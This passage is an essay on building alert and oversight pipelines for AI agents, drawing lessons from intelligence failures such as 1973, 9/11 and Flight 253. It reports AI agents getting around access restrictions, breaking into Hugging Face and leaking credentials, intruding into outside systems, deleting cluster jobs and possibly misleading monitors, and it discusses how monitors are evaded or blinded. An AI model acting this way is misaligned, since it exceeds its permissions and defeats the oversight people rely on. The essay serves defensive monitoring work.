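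There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the reassuring half of this. First, an agent that is only trying to complete its task may mislead a monitor that gets in its way, and the false record does the same damage whatever the motive. Second, current methods would be worst at finding successful long-term deception, so its absence from the list of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. It is still some evidence, because an agent that deceived badly would probably have been caught by now. METR, for instance, found no sign that OpenAI's agents had succeeded in tampering with their reasoning.

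A developer needs to know which kind of misleading evidence it has, because the remedies differ. For most alerts, it doesn't need to determine intent.

| Source of misleading evidence | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volume | The sign is equally common whether or not agents know about the monitor |
| Training | Mentions of the behavior fall between model versions, but the actions don't |
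| An agent acting to mislead | The record or the behavior changes when the agent thinks someone is watching |

The last row is only suggestive, because an honest agent may also write less when it knows about a monitor, and a very capable deceiver might not change anything a test could detect.

### Evidence the agent doesn't control

The Soviet evacuation was valuable evidence because Sadat couldn't stage it or stop it. Developers can look for evidence with the same property. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The team could see that the traffic was unusual without interpreting the model's reasoning about simulated people.

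Independence depends on who produces the evidence, not on how many monitors read it. Five monitors reading one transcript all rely on what the agent wrote in it. Counting them as independent checks would repeat the mistake the United States made in 1973, when it checked Israel's conclusion against estimates that came from Israel.

Some logs should therefore be out of the agent's reach. A separate system should write them, using credentials the agent doesn't have, and should allow new entries but no changes to old ones. This also protects against accidents, since an agent told to tidy up a project can delete a log without meaning to hide anything. The transcript can still help explain what the logs show, but the agent's own explanation shouldn't be enough to close an alert about that agent.

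### When a source goes quiet

Before the attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas knocked out cameras in observation towers, and three observation balloons stopped working. Both kinds of failure were on the army's traditional list of war indicators. Bar writes that the division guarding the border knew about the failures, but nobody raised an alert, and the repairs were put off until after the holiday. People treated the failures as a maintenance problem, which would have been right on most days.

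How much a silence means depends on how often it happens for innocent reasons. If each of three balloons is out of action on 5 percent of ordinary days, independently of the others, all three will be out together on about one day in 8,000. If wind grounds them all together, that might happen on one day in 30, and the coincidence means little. A record of past outages and their causes would show which situation applies.

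According to the Department of Defense history, Zeira refused in 1973 to activate a covert warning system that Israel had behind Egyptian lines for emergencies. Some Israeli historians argue that his superiors thought the system was running and were reassured when they heard nothing from it.

A monitor can avoid this by sending a routine message every few minutes, so that its own failure sets off an alert. A developer can apply the same idea to transcripts by treating a missing stretch or a sudden drop in the length of the reasoning as something to explain. Short reasoning will usually have an ordinary cause, such as an easier task or a new model version. To keep the number of alerts manageable, a developer might compare each agent with others doing the same work and look first at agents with dangerous permissions.

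### Keeping the monitor out of training

Google cited its accidental training run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. The same principle applies to any signal a monitor uses. If training rewards a model for a low suspicion score, the score will fall, but nobody can be sure whether the model's behavior improved or the monitor just stopped detecting the bad behavior.

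Under this rule, developers can't train on a monitor's alerts, which is frustrating because the alerts are a ready-made list of things they would like their models to stop doing. A reasonable compromise is to train on direct evidence of the outcome, such as whether a solution works on new cases, and keep the monitor's score for checking the result. A model can game the outcome measure too, but the monitor might still detect it.

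A team can easily break the rule by accident, even when no penalty is involved. Suppose it trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alerts. That version may be the best behaved, or it may be the one that writes least about what it does. Rewriting an agent's instructions until the alerts stop creates the same ambiguity. OpenAI's new prompt reduced the number of agents trying to get around access restrictions, and an obvious way to check this is to see whether refused logins in the server's own records fell by about as much as the alerts did.

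## Getting a warning to someone who will act on it

A reviewer who takes an alert seriously usually can't stop the agent alone. The warning has to reach someone who can, and on the way it may sit in a queue, be summarized, get a severity label and pass through two or three teams. If five people have to pass it on, and each passes on nine out of ten true warnings, only about 59 percent will arrive.

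After the hijackings of 11 September 2001 and the failed bombing of an American airliner bound for Detroit on 25 December 2009, official investigators traced individual warnings from desk to desk to see where they had stopped.

### Three leads in the summer of 2001

Reports that al-Qaeda was about to attack peaked in June and July 2001, though they gave few details and mostly pointed overseas. The 9/11 Commission titled a chapter of its report *The System Was Blinking Red*, after a remark about those weeks by George Tenet, the CIA's director. By late August the FBI also had three leads about people inside the United States. Hill (2002) told a congressional inquiry in *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication* that all three had reached the same section of FBI headquarters.

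On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American aviation schools. Ten people under investigation in his area were studying flying or related subjects. He recommended listing the country's flight schools and seeking visa information about their applicants. An assistant gave the memo to an intelligence specialist because hers was the first non-supervisory name on the address list. She thought it belonged to another unit, but her counterpart there didn't want to take it over, so they shared it. They worried that the visa checks might amount to profiling, and discussed this with colleagues but didn't ask a lawyer. On 7 August they closed the request, noting "no Action at this time". One of them later said she had meant to come back to it.

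The chiefs of both units were on the address list, but neither saw the memo before the attacks because the FBI's computer system forwarded a document only to the person assigned the task. Better delivery might not have helped much, since one of the chiefs received about 100 pieces of mail a day and had his staff read intelligence reports for him. The specialists also didn't know that in 1999 headquarters had asked 24 field offices to look into another terrorist group's plan to send aviation students.

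The commission doubted that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot. Its author was thinking of bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. But the memo might have made headquarters take the next lead more seriously.

In mid-August the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The case agent suspected he was planning a hijacking. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his visa, which ended the lessons. The FBI needed a warrant to search his laptop, but headquarters thought the evidence was too weak to get one.

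On 4 September headquarters sent six other agencies a summary of the case that gave the known facts but left out the agent's suspicion of a hijacking. The summary also offered an innocent explanation, a comment from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that Middle Easterners often attended American flight schools. The Minneapolis supervisor sent the agent to the local FAA office to supply what was missing, apparently without result. Tenet had heard about Moussaoui on 23 August but regarded him as the FBI's business. The commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director had heard about him.

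The remaining lead concerned two of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In early 2000 the CIA received reports that Mihdhar held a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. In June 2001 an FBI analyst showed agents in New York a surveillance photograph of Mihdhar. She held back intelligence reports about him because they carried warnings against sharing them with criminal investigators. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about the visa and the flight but didn't mention them, because he thought he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed he would have spoken up if he knew anything. Mihdhar got a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

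Another FBI analyst, going through the old files in her free time, realized on 21 August what they meant. Both men were added to the State Department's watchlist on 24 August, but they were already in the country. The request to find Mihdhar reached the FBI's New York office on 28 August. Its sender wanted a quick start but labeled it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. The job went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. When an experienced criminal investigator asked to join the search, the sender told him the rules forbade it, and he replied that "someday someone will die". The commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules and that he could have taken part. It thought finding the men in time would still have taken luck as well as skill.

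### A father's warning in 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended toward Detroit. The bomb caught fire instead of exploding, and people on board overpowered him. Five weeks earlier his father had told officers at the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and was planning to go to Yemen.

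The White House (2010) review found that the State Department had misspelled Abdulmutallab's name and so wrongly concluded that he had no valid US visa. The Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) traces the mistake to one letter left out when the name was typed into a program that didn't allow for spelling errors.

Embassy officials also recommended putting him on the No Fly List. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), officials at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) thought the evidence justified only an entry in a general database. Congress had created NCTC after 2001 to bring all terrorism intelligence together. Its watchlisting office processed the information that arrived and didn't look for more. A CIA office did look,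 but its limited name search missed key reports in the database it searched. Meanwhile, other reports described an unnamed Nigerian associated with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

The State Department could have revoked the visa itself, but it relied on the intelligence agencies to decide who was dangerous enough for a watchlist. The agencies applied their own standard to the father's report and found it insufficient. Their staff didn't think the rules let them give extra weight to a warning like his. Each office may have judged its own evidence correctly, but the combined evidence would have looked much more alarming.

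The reviews disagree about whether information sharing was part of the problem. The White House concluded it was not, because analysts at the CIA and NCTC could see all the relevant reports. In views attached to the Senate report, Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr replied that some of the failures of 2001 had happened again. They have a point, since the CIA didn't send out one key report until after the attack, and a misconfigured computer profile kept an FBI analyst from reading others. But people with full access missed the connection too, so more sharing would probably not have been enough.

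The agencies had access to the reports, but connecting them was nobody's particular job. NCTC told the Senate committee that no single body bore the whole responsibility. The Intelligence Community Review Panel found that at each step of watchlisting "someone assumes that someone else took the hard substantive look". Having two agencies do the same analysis can reduce the number of plots caught if each relies on the other. Suppose one office working alone would catch 70 percent of plots. Two such offices would catch 91 percent between them if their misses were independent. If each relaxes because the other exists and catches only 40 percent, the pair will catch 64 percent even with independent misses, which is less than the single office would catch.

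All this is clearer in hindsight. The father's report was one of thousands, and the panel wasn't certain that officials would have approved a No Fly nomination even if they had seen all the evidence. After the attack, nominations to the watchlists rose so steeply that the panel feared the agencies were creating their own noise.

### The same filters at an AI developer

At an AI developer, the safety team typically reads transcripts, the security team monitors telemetry, and the research team knows what an experiment is for. Suppose an agent logs in from an unusual machine, its transcript gets a moderate suspicion score, and its task never required a login. If each team applies its own threshold to its own evidence, all three may dismiss it. An alert at one team should therefore automatically bring in whatever the other two have on the same run, including items below their thresholds, a routine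 that NCTC's watchlisting office lacked.

Confidentiality rules will also stop some warnings, and people tend to apply them more strictly than intended. The 2010 panel met officers who had the authority to share information but held back out of caution. Employees working with customers' data or an unreleased model could easily do the same. A short list of things that anyone may always pass on would help. It could include the run's identifier, the time, the severity and a request to pause the run.

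A severity label determines who receives an alert and how soon, and in an AI pipeline a model often assigns it. The person who chose the "Routine" label in August 2001 knew she wanted a fast response, so a model with less information about the organization will surely mislabel some alerts too. A developer can limit the damage by basing the deadline on the agent's permissions as well as the label, and by letting any reviewer raise a label but requiring a second person to lower one.

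Summaries are harder to fix because everyone needs them. On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush's daily brief included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The next day's version for a wider group of officials kept the title but left out the reference to hijackings and the about 70 related FBI investigations. A model that condenses a long transcript into a paragraph may similarly omit doubts while keeping the events, especially if another model then condenses that paragraph. A better summary would give both the most worrying and the most innocent explanations, list what nobody has checked, and link to the transcript. In the Moussaoui case, the people who knew what was missing had to deliver it by hand, so the reviewer who raised the alarm should also read the summary before it goes out.

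Each severe alert also needs one named owner who stays responsible for it until someone closes it. This would have helped on the night of the 7 October 2023 attack, when different officers each had only part of the information. But a single owner can also bury a warning, as one division's intelligence officer did with the Unit 8200 analyst's warnings before the attack. Reviewers need a way to escalate an alert without going through its owner, and managers must make clear that they want people to use it. In August 2001 the acting head of the Minneapolis office could have taken the Moussaoui case to more senior officials at headquarters but chose not to.

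### Deciding the response in advance

Even a warning that reaches the right person can fail if that person doesn't know what to do about it, as with the 1941 war warning. Wohlstetter's advice to prepare graded responses in advance addresses this problem. Going on full alert for every unclear sign takes too many resources, so planners prepare smaller steps for weaker evidence. The person on duty then only has to recognize which step applies, instead of inventing a response while still arguing about what the signal means.

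The summer of 2001 is decent evidence for this advice. The United States quickly closed its embassy in Yemen after a threat against it, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and put troops in six countries on the highest alert. Agencies working abroad had experience of such threats and what one official called a "playbook". Domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to make one. The attorney general assumed that the FBI was doing whatever was necessary. The comparison is imperfect because the few specific reports pointed overseas, but the difference in response was very large.

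Planning has to cover the signals to watch for as well as the responses. In a passage reproduced in *Foresight — and Hindsight*, the commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never worked out the telltale signs of a suicide hijacking, such as possible terrorists learning to fly large jets, so the warning system was not looking for reports like the Phoenix memo or the news of Moussaoui's arrest.

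The arrest was a good example of a small step. The agents couldn't prove a hijacking plot, but they could show that he had overstayed his visa, and that was enough to stop the lessons. AI developers can take many similar steps, such as freezing a password, cutting off an agent's network access or pausing a run, and can usually undo them within minutes. Part of a plan might look like this.

| What the monitor reports | Immediate step | Who may pause the run | If nobody answers |
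|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at a refused login | Save the logs and look for linked alerts | The run's owner or a reviewer | Review it the next working day |
| Use of another team's password | Freeze the password | Anyone on call | Pause the run after 30 minutes |
| Activity outside the agent's sandbox | Cut network access and pause the run | The system does it automatically | The run stays paused |

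Researchers running an experiment know best whether odd behavior is normal for it, but they also lose the most from a pause. A security responder has less to lose but knows less about the experiment. Since a pause is easier to reverse than most harm, it makes sense to let either of them pause a run and to require agreement from someone outside the research team before restarting it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. The agents in Minneapolis had to show that Moussaoui belonged to a foreign power before they could search his laptop. A free country has good reason to require such proof, because suspects have rights. That reason hardly applies to pausing a software agent on its developer's own computers, so the developer can require whoever wants the run to continue to show that it is safe.

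### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI reversed the burden of proof in this way in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

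The rule's effect depends on how many alerts are still undecided at the deadline. In the earlier example of ten million runs a month, two independent monitors left 108 alerts, 8 of them real. Suppose all 108 count as severe, and within half an hour responders clear 70 of the false ones and confirm 3 of the real ones. That leaves 35 undecided, 5 of them real. If responders had to prove harm before stopping anything, those 5 harmful runs would continue. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer pauses all 35 runs, including the 30 harmless ones.

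If each false pause wastes $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, the 30 a month would cost $600,000. They would be worth it if pausing a harmful run prevents more than $120,000 of damage on average. That seems likely for agents with dangerous permissions but unlikely for an agent that tidies spreadsheets, which is a good reason to restrict the rule to severe alerts. However, the restricted rule would not pause a dangerous run that the monitor labels as moderate.

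A fixed deadline also makes pausing easier for the person on call. At three in the morning, a junior responder can stop an expensive experiment because the deadline has passed, without having to accuse anyone's agent of misbehaving. This may be the rule's biggest benefit, because people who doubt their own judgment are otherwise likely to wait for someone more senior.

Frequent false pauses would weaken the rule, though. Researchers who keep losing time to them will press for a higher severity threshold, and responders may accept the first innocent explanation they find at minute 29. OpenAI's word "conclusively" should discourage this only if clearing an alert requires a check that someone else can see. A developer can detect this by recording when responders clear alerts and having a second person recheck those cleared in the last few minutes before the deadline. Pauses can also do damage,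 for example by interrupting an agent halfway through moving a database, so engineers need to build safe stopping points into long tasks.

Responders also have to answer the page. If they miss one page in ten, about 11 of the month's 108 alerts will get no response, and an average of 0.8 harmful runs a month will continue as a result. A backup responder would reduce that number, but by less on a public holiday when both are away. OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers within a short time.

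For some incidents, a 30-minute response is too slow even if everyone is awake. On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 04:35, and by 05:04 live credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the agents' shared message board. A team paged at the moment of the upload would still have had one of its 30 minutes left at 05:04. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents prepared for days, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for.

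The alternative is to stop the run first and investigate afterwards. If half an hour of idle time costs $1,000, stopping all 108 runs would add about $100,000 a month in false stops to the $600,000 above, but the 8 harmful runs would no longer have an extra half hour to continue. With only the first monitor and its 10,000 false alerts, the same policy would cost $10 million a month. Automatic stops are practical only after good filtering, or for a few signs that hardly ever occur in harmless work. The system that stops runs should be beyond the agents' reach, and it should cancel any credentials they have copied, which would otherwise still work after the run stops.

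### When a team of agents handles the alert

AI agents can investigate an alert in much less than 30 minutes, and OpenAI already uses several automated layers before a person sees one. But dividing the work among agents can recreate the problem NCTC had. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model and found that the teams often paid less attention to safety.

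In the main experiment, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to make it catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. One version of the experiment used a single agent. In the other, a manager agent divided the job into eight parts, and eight coding agents each built one.

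With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but no more than about 5 for two less capable models. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even of the same team on a different task.

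Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the analysis adjusted for these behaviors. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that read the transcripts was also given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

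Designers of triage pipelines can learn the most from the remedies that failed. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

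Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work and gave to each coding agent with its part. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead, since it made agents more cautious in their own parts without making them test the whole program more often.

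All five models were Claude models, and none of the tasks involved sorting alerts. The sepsis result also measures how teams balanced safety against cost, which is different from overlooking an attack. Still, a triage pipeline divides labor the same way if one agent searches the logs, another writes the summary and a third sets the severity. In 2010, Senators Chambliss and Burr reached a similar conclusion about people, arguing that overlapping efforts are valuable but can't replace one body with final responsibility.

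In a triage pipeline, the lead would be one agent that follows an alert from the first flag to the final decision and can reopen any step, such as a search that returned nothing. The specification would list the outcomes the team must not miss. Any agent could pause a run, but only the lead could propose closing a severe alert, and a named person would have to agree.

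## Testing whether the pipeline would give warning

A pipeline that raises no serious alerts may be watching well-behaved agents, or it may be missing what they do wrong. The second happened with a set of Anthropic classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received the chats that the classifiers flagged. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed in the affected chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

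A lack of reports can be slight evidence that a pipeline is failing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a monitor is blind to some serious kind of misbehavior, and a working monitor would report a case in one month out of twenty. After a year with no reports, the chance that the monitor is blind rises to 17 percent, because a blind monitor was certain to report nothing and a working one had a 54 percent chance of doing so. For the same reason, a good record is weak evidence that a monitor works. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was wrong only twice.

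### What a random audit can rule out

The most direct check is for people to read a random sample of the runs that the pipeline dismissed. If they find no misses in *n* runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. A team that reads 3,000 dismissed runs and finds no misses can conclude that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 10,000 misses in ten million dismissed runs.

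| Misses among 10 million dismissed runs | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

To lower the bound to ten misses, readers would have to check three million runs and find nothing, which at five minutes per run is about 125 years of full-time work. They would also have to recognize every case. If they overlooked 30 percent, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean runs would be about 14,000 misses.

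Audits are much better at finding faults in the pipeline itself, which tend to affect many runs at once. If a setting has switched off monitoring for 1 percent of traffic, a random sample of 300 runs from the server logs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one unmonitored run. Checking whether a run has a score takes seconds. Anthropic could probably have found its classifier gap this way within weeks.

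A developer can also focus the audit on the dismissed runs with the highest suspicion scores. Suppose the pipeline has missed 20 harmful runs, and half of them are among the 30,000 highest-scoring dismissed runs. Reading 3,000 runs chosen at random from that group gives a 65 percent chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 0.6 percent for 3,000 chosen at random from all dismissed runs. But a focused audit cannot find misbehavior that the monitor scores as entirely innocent, so the developer still has to choose some runs at random from the full set.

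In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported spending tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check the models that scored its training runs and behavioral tests. A substantial minority of this reading used random samples or other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores, and it found few important misses. This is reassuring about common errors, but even if reviewers had spent 50 hours reading 600 random transcripts and found no misses, the miss rate could still be 0.5 percent.

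The same arithmetic applies when a monitor reads only a sample. At the time, Anthropic's pipeline covered 0.2 percent of some less common internal traffic that involved tools. The company's four intrusions into outside systems came from seven runs. A monitor sampling at that rate would have had about a 1.4 percent chance of reading at least one of the seven.

### Planting cases with known answers

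Airports make up for the shortage of real cases with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener spots it and presses a button, the software reveals that it was a test. Managers learn how often each screener catches the inserted threats during ordinary work. Screeners also see targets more often, which should help counter the tendency to miss rare ones.

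The projected images test only whether a screener recognizes the kinds of object in the software's library. In 2015, when the United States had been using such images for years, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, and a checkpoint can fail even if its screeners are excellent at spotting threats on the screen.

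Anthropic has tried the equivalent on its own monitoring. For the April update, it planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage of the pipeline brought four of them to a researcher's attention. With five cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. If Anthropic had planted 60 cases and all had reached a researcher, it could have put the rate above 95 percent, at least for cases like those.

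Real incidents were harder to catch than synthetic ones. The monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behavior, but only five of seven internal transcripts that Anthropic had selected for recklessness or security risk. In two other real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged parts of both, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it focused on the most serious risks Anthropic had listed. These numbers are too small to measure the gap between real and synthetic cases reliably, but they are enough to show that a perfect score on synthetic cases shouldn't be taken as the pipeline's recall.

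A planted test covers only the situations its designer thought of. After the four intrusions, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one. In an earlier exercise, an alignment audit failed to detect a deliberately misaligned model whose harmful behavior appeared only in circumstances the audit didn't reproduce. Anthropic's monitoring did catch that model, which is a good reason to use both audits and monitoring.

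Developers can use outsiders to come up with tests they might not think of themselves. Anthropic now builds tests from incidents at other companies as well as its own. It also let a METR staff member attack the monitoring pipeline for three weeks, which revealed several weaknesses its own staff hadn't known about. An old incident with the names, tools and order of events changed is probably a better test than an invented case of a malicious agent, since real agents seem to misbehave in less dramatic ways.

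The planted case should go through the whole pipeline, from the log to the person on call. Anthropic's five transcripts tested the filters, but some failures occur only after that stage. Drills can also make responders doubt real alerts. When civilian air traffic controllers called the military for help on 11 September 2001, the military first asked whether this was an exercise, because one was under way. Responders need a quick way to check whether an alert is a test, and should treat it as real until they have checked. Afterwards, someone has to remove the planted runs from the archive of past alerts, or a triage model may learn from them that alarming runs are usually drills.

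### Using what other people noticed

Staff reports provide cases that no tester invented. If employees independently report 25 incidents and the monitor had already flagged 24, its recall looks like 96 percent. OpenAI's monitor had flagged everything that employees reported.

Employees and monitors tend to notice the same incidents, so checking the monitor against employee reports can overstate its recall. Suppose there are 100 incidents, half of them conspicuous and half subtle. The monitor catches 48 of the conspicuous ones and 10 of the subtle ones, so its real recall is 58 percent. If employees report 25 conspicuous incidents and no subtle ones, the comparison will still put recall at about 96 percent. A reported incident that the monitor missed is therefore much more informative than one it caught, and a developer should find out why the monitor missed it before including it in an average.

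Rescoring old transcripts with a newer monitor can find subtler cases. Suppose a new monitor reads a million old dismissals and flags 500, and reviewers confirm that 6 contain misbehavior. The old pipeline then missed at least 6 in a million, or about 60 in ten million if the rest of the traffic was similar. Combining this with a clean audit of 3,000 runs gives a range of 60 to 10,000 misses in ten million. That range is very wide, but a single number would understate the uncertainty. The lower figure will be too low if the new monitor shares the old one's blind spots.

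Anthropic has also tested new monitors on its agents' past intrusions. Its live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding products would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read agents' reasoning after the fact caught all but the most serious incident, which they missed because the agent's mistaken account of its surroundings misled the monitor too.

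The failure is more informative than the successes because the monitors' designers already knew about the incidents. OpenAI's retrospective test of its own monitoring has the same weakness. A fairer test would fix the monitor and its threshold before applying them to incidents the designers had never seen.

### Why old evidence looks obvious

Knowing how events turned out also distorts judgments about the people involved. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 percent. Other groups read that the Gurkhas had won or that the fighting had ended in stalemate, and each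 group tended to rate the outcome it had read about as more likely. The outcome people read about also affected which facts in the account they considered relevant.

In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect persisted. He and Ruth Beyth also had students estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

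In a post-mortem, the investigator starts from the harmful run and works backwards. The refused login, the borrowed password and the odd summary stand out, and a reviewer who dismissed them looks careless. The investigator doesn't see the 200 other runs that month that had the same three features and did no harm. Post-mortems that blame people for missing "obvious" signs also tend to produce a new rule for each sign, and every one of those rules will flag harmless runs.

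An AI developer can guard against hindsight bias better than a commission of inquiry can. It can mix the missed alert with 50 similar alerts from harmless runs, cut every transcript off at the point where the original reviewer decided, and give the set to reviewers who don't know about the incident. If they escalate the missed alert and only two of the others, the original reviewer probably made a mistake. If they escalate it along with 30 of the others, or escalate none at all, the fault lies with the evidence or the threshold. Recording a probability with every dismissal would also help, because nobody would have to rely on memory. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently reduced the bias, and this takes less work.

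### Attacks that failed

A post-mortem of a failure, however fair, leaves out the cases that reviewers stopped, and an investigator needs those for comparison. Suppose reviewers had dismissed an earlier, related alert in nine of ten serious incidents. If they had also dismissed one in nine of ten cases that they eventually stopped, the dismissals don't explain why they stopped some cases but not others. Most of the literature on surprise attack has this problem because researchers chose cases in which the attack succeeded.

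Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) is valuable mainly because it looks at both failures and successes. It compares Pearl Harbor with Midway, and the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa with a 1993 plot to bomb landmarks in New York. Officials had broad, strategic warnings in the failures as well as the successes. In New York the FBI also had an informant among the plotters, and agents arrested several of them while they were mixing explosives. Dahl concluded that broad warnings are fairly easy to get but rarely enough on their own.

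Dahl's article *The Plots that Failed* (2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over 25 years. Most of those that the authorities thwarted were discovered through informants, undercover officers and tips from the public, not by analysts piecing together scattered clues. This somewhat weakens the hope that better linking of weak signals will solve monitoring. However, the plots that police stop may be the clumsier ones, and plots that the plotters quietly abandoned hardly appear in the data.

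Betts quotes a related puzzle from the historian Avi Shlaim. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because surprise is lost, the successful warning looks like a false alarm. AI developers face this problem less often, because a system that blocks an action can record the attempt. They should keep those records as carefully as they keep records of disasters, and compare the two.

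### Betts's case that failure is inevitable

Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge their judgments, and reforms decay as people forget the disaster. Above all, leaders often receive correct warnings and don't believe them. According to an essay from E-International Relations, he still expected modest reforms to make errors less likely, though he thought each would create problems elsewhere.

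Assuming the worst about every threat, for example, costs a lot and makes people less sensitive to real threats. Merging agencies reduces rivalry but also removes competing views. Encouraging several opinions lets leaders choose the one they already preferred. Rules about which evidence to prefer can fail in opposite directions. A US Senate committee criticized officials in the 1974 Cyprus crisis for preferring the latest raw reports to finished analysis, but the 1973 failure came largely from trusting finished analysis over the raw signs.

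The reforms that Israelis proposed after the 1973 war are good evidence for Betts's argument. They included an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, more autonomy for civilian agencies and a central unit for evaluating intelligence. The United States already had or had tried a counterpart to each, yet it also failed to foresee the war.

Israel also created a devil's advocate unit in military intelligence to argue against the prevailing view, which on paper looks like a very good remedy for the failure of 1973. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers wrote papers contradicting the other departments and could send them directly to the head of military intelligence and other decision makers.

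The unit was in place on 7 October 2023. Either it failed to shake the belief that Hamas was deterred, or its arguments never changed what commanders did. Betts's theory allows for both, and he had warned that people easily discount an objection when they know that making it is someone's job. The most detailed challenge came from V., the Unit 8200 analyst, who had no such job. Her warnings stopped at the Gaza Division, so a skeptic at headquarters could have done little about them.

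One disaster in fifty years doesn't prove that the unit was useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented. Betts himself later recommended something similar. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's *Enemies of Intelligence*, says Betts wanted every major estimate to include a generalist who would argue that things were about to change. Dujmovic adds that Israel had been using such a system for years.

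The rarity of wars is also the main difficulty with the inevitability argument. Some failures will almost certainly happen whatever anyone does, but that doesn't help a manager decide whether a particular reform is worthwhile. The manager needs to know how much the reform would reduce the failure rate, and there are too few wars to measure this.

### What changes when the past can be rerun

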